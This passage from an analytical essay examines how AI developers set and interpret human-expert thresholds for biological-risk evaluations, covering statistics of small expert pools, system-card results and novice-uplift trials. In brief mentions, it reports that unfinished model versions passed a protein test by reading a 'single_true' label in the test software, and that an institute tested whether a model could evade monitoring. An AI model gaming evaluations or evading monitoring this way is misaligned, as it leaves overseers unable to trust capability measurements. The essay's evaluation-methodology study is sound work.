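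The hard part is deciding what share of the pool each specialty should have. Baselines for general intelligence can at least copy a known population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education or the equivalent, under the same conditions as the AI system. But no census lists the people who could advise someone on a failed virology experiment. Testers could choose the shares explicitly, such as one third virologists, one third other microbiologists and one third protein engineers, and publish a score for each group. The groups would then have to be larger than they are now. Even the fictional 15-person pool in *STREAM (ChemBio)* contains six microbiologists and only two virologists, and two people are too few for a meaningful 80th percentile.

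### Getting more out of the answers

Some remedies need no new experts. The simplest is to assume that scores are normally distributed, which lets the tester estimate the 80th percentile from the mean and standard deviation of all 12 scores instead of only the two or three nearest to it. *Comparison of alternative approaches for difference, noninferiority, and equivalence testing* recommends statistical tests for percentiles of this kind and supplies programs for calculating the sample size. In the invented pool, the assumption gives a 95% interval from about 30% to about 47%, which is a little narrower than the distribution-free interval and has a higher stated coverage. However, the interval depends on the assumption, and 12 scores are too few to check it. Scores from a pool of nine generalists and three specialists may well have two peaks, whereas a normal distribution has one.

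A tester can also extend the bootstrap to the experts and the questions. In each round, the tester draws 12 experts at random from the 12, allowing repeats, and draws a new set of questions in the same way from those the experts answered. The tester then recalculates the threshold and the model's score on those questions and subtracts the threshold from the score. If the middle 95% of the differences lies above zero, the model has passed by more than sampling error is likely to explain. The threshold and the model's score are based on the same questions so that a hard batch, which lowers everyone's score, does not count for or against the model.

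This requires only some computing time, provided the tester has kept each expert's answer to each question. But it can't add information the pool lacks. A typical round contains only about eight different experts, and no round can produce a threshold above the best expert's score, although the true 80th percentile has a 6.9% chance of being above that score. Drawing questions at random also adds to the luck already in the scores, which pushes the threshold up further. The tester has to estimate that bias and subtract it.

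Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals more directly with short and uneven tests. In its simplest form, every expert has a skill θ, every question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An expert whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If her skill is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. A program estimates the skills and difficulties together from the whole table of answers.

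Suppose one expert gets 50% on hard questions with difficulty 1, and another gets 60% on easy ones with difficulty −1. The first has a skill of 1 and the second about −0.6, so the expert with the lower score is clearly better. Estimating skill this way would be especially useful for SecureBio's tests, where each virologist answers a personal selection of questions. The method can also estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from luck. The tester can then convert the 80th percentile of skill into an expected score on the full test, which removes most of the upward bias from short tests.

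The main drawback is that this method needs many answers to each question. If 30% of scientists could answer a question and 12 try it, the number who succeed will often be anywhere from two to five, so the estimate of its difficulty is very rough. In SecureBio's test, 36 virologists shared 322 questions, so each question had even fewer answers. Testers could use AI models' answers to estimate the difficulties, since models are cheap to run, but questions that are hard for models are not always hard for people. A single skill θ may also be the wrong way to describe a pool in which virologists and protein engineers know different things.

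Published formulas for sample size do not always account for the error from short tests. *Continuous Norming Approaches*, a review of how psychologists construct test norms, notes that one well-developed set of formulas leaves out the test's reliability. A tester who used such formulas to plan an expert pool would recruit enough people but still get a threshold that was too high.

### Several human groups on one scale

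A single threshold doesn't show how much ability differs between kinds of experts. In its LessWrong post, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tries to show these differences by placing several groups of people on one scale. The post builds on Rosetta Stone, a method that researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed to compare models that have never taken the same tests. The method uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The lab added the groups of people to the data as if they were models.

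| Human group | Position on the scale | Lead over the next group down |
|---|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.56 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 0.43 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Average human | 0.55 | None |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54, level with the domain experts, and GPT-5 scores 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. Replacing specialists with generalists seems to matter more than twice as much as replacing one expert with a committee, since the first change shifts the score by 1.00 and the second by 0.43.

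The numbers are given to two decimal places, but they are much less precise than that. Most groups' numbers are based on only two to four scores, some of them from tiny pools. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the "skilled generalist" is one doctoral student in computer science, who got 40%, and the "top performer" is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90%. On one of the domain experts' tests, their score is an estimate by the test's makers. The committees and the individual experts didn't take any of the same tests, so the 0.43 gap between them depends entirely on how hard those tests are for AI models.

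The scale also assumes that a single kind of ability explains all the scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly ones that are easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because the average humans had mainly taken common-sense tests that models used to fail, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The researchers acknowledge this problem and are working on a version with several scales.

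None of the human scores behind the main results comes from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, so the scale can't yet replace the 36.4%. To build a scale that could, testers would need novices, general biologists and specialists to take several of the same biology tests, with enough people in each group to estimate where that group falls on the scale. They could reasonably start with the scores SecureBio already has from experts on three related tests.

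## How developers and institutes have used the thresholds

In April 2025, OpenAI classified its model o3 as below High capability in biology. In August, it decided to treat GPT-5 as High. It would have been hard to tell from the two models' biology scores alone which one was treated as High.

OpenAI explained the April decision in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. Both models exceeded the 63% expert score on the tacit-knowledge test but did not exceed the experts' 80% consensus score. OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts already know the field. It also wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to be able to do so soon.

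In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. But o3 had the highest score on the tacit-knowledge test, and GPT-5 beat it by only one percentage point on TroubleshootingBench. SecureBio tested GPT-5 and o3 and found them about equally capable. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the virology test and o3 scored 42.0%, while on World-Class Biology GPT-5 scored 47.6% and o3 scored 44.1%.

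So the classification changed although the scores hardly did. In April, OpenAI had announced that it was investing more in safeguards against biological misuse. Perhaps those safeguards were ready by the summer, which would have made a cautious classification easier to adopt, but this is conjecture. Passing or missing an expert score did not determine either decision.

### Higher thresholds, same classification

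OpenAI has kept the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench since August 2025. On the other three tests, it has dropped the lower human figure or replaced it with a higher one.

| Test | GPT-5 card (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 card (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42% and 54% | 54% | 54% |
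| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% and 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% | 22.1% | 31% |

The higher thresholds haven't yet moved a model out of High, but they do affect how to interpret the results. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the 80% consensus on the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals counted as successes. It scored 83.8% with refusals counted that way and 65% otherwise. Both scores would have exceeded the old 63% threshold.

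The OpenAI card for GPT-5.5, published in April, reports that every model scored below 54% on ProtocolQA. On the tacit-knowledge test, even GPT-5.5 Pro, at 81.67%, beat the consensus by only one question out of 60. The card also reports SecureBio's finding that a late test version of GPT-5.5 beat "all expert human scores" on SecureBio's own fixed question sets. These results are compatible because different experts took SecureBio's tests, and a model can beat every individual on one test without beating a consensus on another.

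OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group in June 2026 as a family of three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology. It had never before given that classification, in any category, to the smaller, faster members of a family. Sol, the largest, scored 55.5% on the virology questions and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench. Terra had the highest score on the tacit-knowledge test, 84.1% with refusals counted as successes. A smaller model would not normally outperform a larger one on biology knowledge, so Terra's lead may be due to a difference in refusals or to chance.

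GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI gives two scores for it on each test, the second of which counts refusals as successes.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's original score | With refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

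Astra passes two thresholds on its original scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI cited those three results when it decided to treat the model as High, as it had with GPT-5.6. OpenAI has not published a rule for how many tests a model must pass, so we can't tell whether two would have been enough. It warned that Astra refused more often than earlier models, and attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, not to greater ability.

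SecureBio's tests of Astra show how much test conditions can affect a score. The original card reported that Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Bio, against 67.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On October 30, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI corrected Astra's score to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the comparison models had not. The correction widened the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from 6 points to 8.4.

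### Can a model saturate a test at 48%?

GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggested that the tests might be saturated and the differences might be due to noise. In the Astra card, it said it was considering retiring both tests.

Saturation usually means that models have reached a ceiling, but a model that scores 48% on TroubleshootingBench misses more than half of the questions. TroubleshootingBench could still be saturated if the highest achievable score is well below 100%, for example because the answer key has errors or some questions lack the information needed to solve them. Refusals also lower scores, by up to 15 points for Astra.

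The test is saturated in a looser sense, because OpenAI's leading models now all pass the 36.4% threshold and passing it no longer helps to distinguish them. This is a reason to compare new models using a harder test or a higher bar, but not to doubt the earlier results. If OpenAI retires the test, it should keep publishing how the last models to take it compared with the 12 scientists. Otherwise, readers of later cards might see only the tests on which people are still ahead.

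Eight weeks after the Astra card, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) still included the test alongside ProtocolQA.

### One set of weights, two refusal policies

GPT-Rosalind-6, the subject of that addendum, is a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI offers only to organisations it approves. Infobae reports that it has the same weights (internal parameters) as Astra and received no further training. The two differ in which requests they will answer and who may use them. Comparing them therefore shows how changing the refusals affects a test score when the underlying model stays the same.

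| Tacit-knowledge test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Original score | 63.3% (38 of 60) | 78.3% (47 of 60) |
| With refusals as successes | 90.0% (54 of 60) | 85.0% (51 of 60) |

The original score rose by 15 points without the model learning any biology. The adjusted score, which counts refusals as successes, fell by five points because GPT-Rosalind-6 attempted some questions that Astra had refused and got some of them wrong.

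If both systems have the same knowledge and chance differences between runs are small, their real score is between 47 and 51 right answers. The experts' consensus score of 48 is within that range. GPT-Rosalind-6 effectively refused four questions, and would have matched the experts by getting one of them right or beaten them by getting two right.

By a rough estimate, GPT-Rosalind-6 would have scored above the consensus if it had answered the four questions it refused. The estimate assumes that those four were among the 16 that Astra refused. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered nine of the other 12 correctly, or 75%. At the same rate, it would get three of the four right, for a total of 50 out of 60, or 83.3%. That would be two questions above the consensus, a lead small enough for a few badly worded questions to reverse.

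OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at High because the model passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The commentator thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classified both as High in biology and chemistry, and that their results on the tests for that level were slightly worse than before. As with GPT-5 in 2025, a small change in the scores did not change the classification.

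### Why people still lead on ProtocolQA

No model in these cards has reached 54% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Models easily pass the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which tests much the same skill, so the ProtocolQA scores don't show that models are especially weak at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

The models' scores on the two tests are similar. GPT-5.6 Sol got 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, a difference of 4.5 points. The human thresholds are 54% and 36.4%, a difference of 17.6 points. Sol therefore fails ProtocolQA and passes TroubleshootingBench mostly because the human experts did better on ProtocolQA.

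The mistakes in ProtocolQA may be easier for people to spot, or the 19 scientists who took it may have been a stronger group than the 12 who took TroubleshootingBench. Both explanations are conjecture, but OpenAI could test them by giving the same people questions from both sets.

The choice of statistic also affects how the models compare with people. The 54% threshold is the scientists' 80th-percentile score, not a consensus score, so their lead doesn't come from combining their answers. The median scientist scored 42%. Sol scored slightly above that, as did Astra when its refusals were counted as successes. OpenAI mentioned the median in the GPT-5 card, but in the sections on this test in the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, it reported only that the models were below the threshold. It would be more informative to say that the best models are about level with the median scientist and clearly behind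 the top fifth.

Another puzzle is how little the models have improved. In December 2024, every model that OpenAI tested on this version scored below 42%. Almost two years later, Astra's original score was 41.36%. Over a similar period, scores on SecureBio's harder virology questions rose from 35% for o1 to about 56% for Astra. Refusals can't explain the difference, since counting them as successes adds only four points to Astra's ProtocolQA score.

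The answer key may be responsible for the low scores. FutureHouse wrote these questions as multiple choice, so the options showed which kinds of fault the writer had in mind. Without them, a model might propose a sensible repair that isn't in the key, and a strict grader would mark it wrong. This would fit the much higher scores on the multiple-choice version, where o1-preview got 81%, though removing the options makes any test harder, even with a sound answer key.

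A flawed answer key would lower people's scores too, and they still got 54%. It would favour them only if they shared the question writers' sense of which fault matters most, or if the grader read their short answers more generously than the models' long ones. Either is possible, but OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it. Biologists could check this directly by looking at a sample of the models' rejected answers, without the key, and judging whether each repair would work. If many would, the marking explains part of the human lead, but if few would, models have been slow to learn something about spotting ordinary laboratory mistakes.

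People also matched or outscored the models on at least one practical task in the GPT-5 card. When SecureBio asked for code to run a laboratory robot, the human baseline was 0.22. The version of o3 without refusals matched it, and the equivalent version of GPT-5 scored 0.15. SecureBio reported that GPT-5 substantially outperformed experienced people on the other agent tasks in that round.

### A formula for the size of the lead

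Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) was the largest early comparison of models with biology experts. It tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Each model took eight biology benchmarks ten times. On the text-only part of SecureBio's virology test, the top score more than quadrupled over the period, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other tests, including the biology questions in GPQA.

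Justen needed to compare leads across tests on which experts had scored very differently, and used this formula, with scores written as fractions:

relative lead = (model − expert) ÷ (1 − expert)

The top line is the model's lead over the experts, and the bottom line is the largest possible lead, since a perfect score is 1. A result of 0 means the model equals the experts, 1 means it got everything right, and a negative result means it did worse than the experts. For o3 on the virology test, the result is (0.438 − 0.221) ÷ (1 − 0.221), or 0.28, so its lead over the average virologist was a little over a quarter of the largest possible lead.

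This is more modest than "twice as good as experts", and both descriptions are correct. Ratios look impressive when the experts' score is low enough for a model to double it. No model can double an expert score of 54%, because the result would be above 100%.

Applied to Astra, with OpenAI's thresholds as the expert scores, the formula gives these results:

| Test | Original score | With refusals as successes |
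|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | −0.83 | 0.50 |

Astra's best and worst results both come from the tacit-knowledge test. The threshold on that test is 80%, which leaves 20 points above it, so the formula divides any lead or shortfall by 0.2. A shortfall of 17 points becomes −0.83, while even a score of zero on the virology test would give only −0.45. The formula works well for comparing models that are ahead of the experts, but when the experts did well, it exaggerates how far behind a model is.

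The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Justen found that models had levelled off well below 100% on several older benchmarks, and suggested that errors in the benchmarks might partly explain this. If the answer key is wrong for one tenth of a test's questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 90%, and the formula will understate models' progress toward the highest achievable score. The same could be true of TroubleshootingBench if its practical maximum is as low as OpenAI's remarks on saturation imply.

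### Other developers and the testing institutes

Anthropic made a precautionary decision similar to OpenAI's two months before the release of ChatGPT agent. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model needed them. The system card for Opus 4 includes a threshold for how much the model helps people, which OpenAI's question sets can't measure. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would bring significant additional risk and that up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. Participants with Opus 4 did about 2.5 times as well as those without it. Anthropic still applied the stronger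 protections because it considered the result too close to the limit.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical, so that a model triggers a warning before it becomes dangerous. In August 2025, it reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind makes this safety margin explicit, while OpenAI handles the same problem through precautionary classification. However, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included no human scores to compare with such a threshold.

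The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does test people. It states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. That figure is a proportion of the experts' score, so if the experts had scored 40%, the best model would have scored 64%, a relative lead of 0.4 by Justen's formula. The institute reports the trend and doesn't decide how developers classify their models. Its contribution to the Astra card covered whether that model could evade monitoring and included no biology scores.

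The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead compared GPT-5.5 with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. OpenAI reports that CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to find out whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical situations relevant to national security. CAISI found no broad increase in such capabilities. This comparison is useful for deciding whether a release increases risk, but it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.5 has High capability, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High, and because the High threshold is about help to novices, while CAISI looked at help to experts.

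SecureBio makes the strongest comparisons with individual people. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had done. On World-Class Bio, one of the four, Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. A model that beats every expert exceeds the threshold whether it is set at the median, the 80th percentile or higher, so disputes about which to use no longer matter for OpenAI's leading models on these tests.

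### Thresholds without human scores

OpenAI also uses thresholds that no expert's test score went into. The GPT-5.5 card contains three of them, each with a different reference point.

The first threshold is based on improvement over the previous model. OpenAI decided in advance that a 30% increase on a set of general biochemistry tasks would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, which OpenAI reports as an increase of 1.35%. It was evidently counting percentage points, so a model would have needed about 61%, almost double its predecessor's score, to reach the threshold. A relative increase of 30% would have required a score of 40.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%, far below 61% but only one point below 40.3%.

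This kind of threshold is cheap and needs no experts, but three successive models could each gain 20 points, 60 in total, without triggering an investigation. OpenAI no longer lists the biochemistry test among the biology evaluations in the GPT-5.6 card.

The threshold of 50% correct applied to a test in which the model had to identify which one of five similar candidate proteins would bind to its target. OpenAI argued for a fairly high bar because biological projects have many steps and errors accumulate. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of success, the project succeeds one time in eight. At 30%, it succeeds about one time in 37. This supports a high bar but not 50% specifically, since the right figure depends on how many steps there are and how easily someone can retry a failed one.

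A model told that exactly one candidate was right could also pass the 50% threshold by guessing, without any knowledge of proteins. OpenAI's April results give the share of problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts, so random guesses would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. OpenAI did not tell the models how many candidates would bind, which prevents this, and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4%. But OpenAI later found that some unfinished versions of its newer models had inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true". It cited this flaw in the Astra card when it retired the test.

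For the third threshold, OpenAI compared the model with Ledidi, a free program for designing DNA sequences. The model had to produce the better design at least 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 13.82% of the time and GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5%. Ledidi is a reasonable baseline because anyone can already use it, so a model adds little unless it does better. The reason for setting the bar so far above 50%, where the two are equal, is less clear. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win, so a model that was usually slightly worse but occasionally far better would fail.

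Between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI surveyed 20 independent experts and changed both design thresholds. The threshold for the protein test fell from 50% to 30%, and the required win rate over Ledidi rose from 80% to 90%. No model was close to either threshold, so the changes didn't affect whether any model met them. The changes show how easily OpenAI can move a threshold that depends on judgment. OpenAI can also change a human baseline by choosing another statistic, but the scientists' answers limit the choice.

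### Asking experts where the line should be

Surveys have since become OpenAI's main way of setting thresholds for Critical, the level above High. The OpenAI card for Astra describes three new tests in which the model must predict unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI set the thresholds for these tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For a fourth test, which it had used before, it set the threshold with advice from experts inside and outside the company.

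| What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-delivery virus package | Rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | R², where 1 is a perfect prediction | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well viruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria will evolve | Negative log-likelihood, where lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

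The experts in these surveys gave opinions about what score would be worrying, not scores of their own. This makes sense because one of the tests asks for predictions about 1,100 sequences, which a biologist would make with software rather than by hand. The expert's role also differs between the High and Critical levels. For High, an expert score stands in for the adviser a novice lacks. Critical concerns help that would let an expert create a new kind of threat, so matching an unaided expert would not show that the model added anything.

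However, opinions about a threshold are harder to check than test scores, because someone else can re-mark the answers of twelve scientists who take a test. Fourteen experts asked to name a worrying R² may have little experience to draw on, and OpenAI doesn't report how much they disagreed. If half had said 0.4 and half 0.8, a threshold of 0.6 would match none of their answers, and Astra would already be at the level that worried the first group. OpenAI acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult and calls its approach preliminary.

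Simple software provides a firmer reference than a survey or a pool of 12 people, because anyone with the data could reproduce its results exactly. On the packaging test, an openly available protein model scored 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, which is clearly better but still below the threshold. For the test on evolution, OpenAI also built a basic predictor from mutations that had recurred in other experimental lines.

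OpenAI could add human baselines to the newest tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. Other biologists could make the same estimates in an afternoon, as long as OpenAI asked them before the academics published the results.

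## What passing the threshold shows and what it does not

GPT-6 Astra answers about 48% of the questions on TroubleshootingBench, 12 points above the threshold. To conclude from this that Astra could help a novice create a biological threat, we have to accept four claims:

1. A model above the threshold answers these questions better than most comparable experts.
2. The questions sample the knowledge that limits a would-be attacker.
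3. A novice can draw that knowledge out of the model and act on it.
4. So the model gives a novice meaningful help.

The first claim has the most support. A threshold based on 12 scientists is too imprecise for a gap of three or four points to mean much, but Astra's lead is larger than that, and OpenAI's leading models outscore every expert on SecureBio's tests. However, most tests give zero both for "I don't know" and for a confident mistake. A novice loses little when an adviser admits ignorance but could lose weeks by following bad advice, so a model and an expert with the same score may not be equally useful.

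### Do the questions cover what an attacker lacks?

The usual objection to the second claim is that making a pathogen takes more than answering questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe two obstacles that these tests hardly assess. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention.

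Ho and Berg also doubt that some of the questions resemble real problems. An attacker who had one of ProtocolQA's faulty protocols, for example, could look up the correct version. This complaint applies less to TroubleshootingBench, because its protocols are not online. Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's virology test much more informative than the other public ones because it deals with practical problems in working with viruses.

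Tests that seem to measure the same skill can also give quite different results for the same model. GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test. BioLP-bench's maker reported these scores in a comment on Luca Righetti's 2024 post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Guessing narrows the gap between models on multiple-choice questions, but probably not by this much, so at least one of the tests must depend on something besides general troubleshooting ability.

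The main reply to the objection is that laboratory know-how includes several kinds of skill, some of which can be put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio distinguish physical skill from expert judgment that people could write down but usually don't. They estimate that a beginner can learn hands-on techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. If so, a novice could learn the techniques by practising and would need an adviser mostly for diagnosis, which the virology test and TroubleshootingBench measure.

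Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills, and that some expert judgment is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. This supports the claim that novices are a threat, but it weakens the case for an expert threshold. If an attacker doesn't need expert judgment, questions that require it are too hard, and a model could give dangerous help while scoring below the experts.

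No set of questions can show whether an attacker has a laboratory. But Ho and Berg point out that many people already have access to one, and the second claim requires only that a lack of knowledge stops some of them. That is plausible, and much easier to defend than the claim that knowledge is the main barrier for everyone.

### Novices with a model at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices can get knowledge out of models. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants had access to either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models as well.

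Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. A 5% chance means odds of 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a chance of about 18%. The share of right answers therefore rose to about three and a half times its earlier level.

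On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for the experts. Novices with models also scored higher than the experts on human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%) but lower on molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet but not models or colleagues. Only ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the multiple-choice and short written tests behind these comparisons.

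Even with help from the models, the novices scored lower on the virology test than o3, one of those models, had scored by itself (43.8%). Their improvement from 5.1% to 27.7% was roughly 60% of what they would have gained by copying o3's answers. OpenAI's current threshold for its version of this test is 31%, so o3 passes it, but the average novice with access to o3 does not.

Part of the reason may be that novices could not tell when to trust a model. Of those who used models, 83.1% tried to verify the answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When people know too little to judge an answer, checking it may lead them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Safeguards seem to have been a smaller problem, because 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

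A novice using a model can also outperform the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. So a novice using a model may score higher or lower than the model does by itself.

### Novices with a model in the laboratory

Acting on a model's advice is harder than copying its answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site of how well novices act on such advice. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

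Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

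The main outcome, set in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
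|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by one of the researchers, the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

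Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimate that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though a benefit is more likely.

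Other results also point to modest help. In the group with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further with them, but not finish the hardest ones.

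This trial is the most direct evidence on whether a model that passes an expert threshold can help novices in practice. Participants in the group with access to models could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but they were no more likely than the other participants to complete the core tasks. A model can therefore score highly on these tests and still give little practical help, at least to untrained people using the models of mid-2025.

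### Did skill or bad advice hold them back?

A lack of physical skill may explain the trial's result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But more than half of the participants with only the internet successfully grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn basic techniques fairly quickly.

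Another explanation is that people used the models badly. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, people who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably better at growing cells.

Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' conversations and notebooks to investigate how much the wrong answers mattered. The analysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, concentrates on assembling DNA. Before starting this task in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and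 a suitable method for joining them, both of which they could do on a computer.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 made the correct products. This suggested that most had failed in the lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method.

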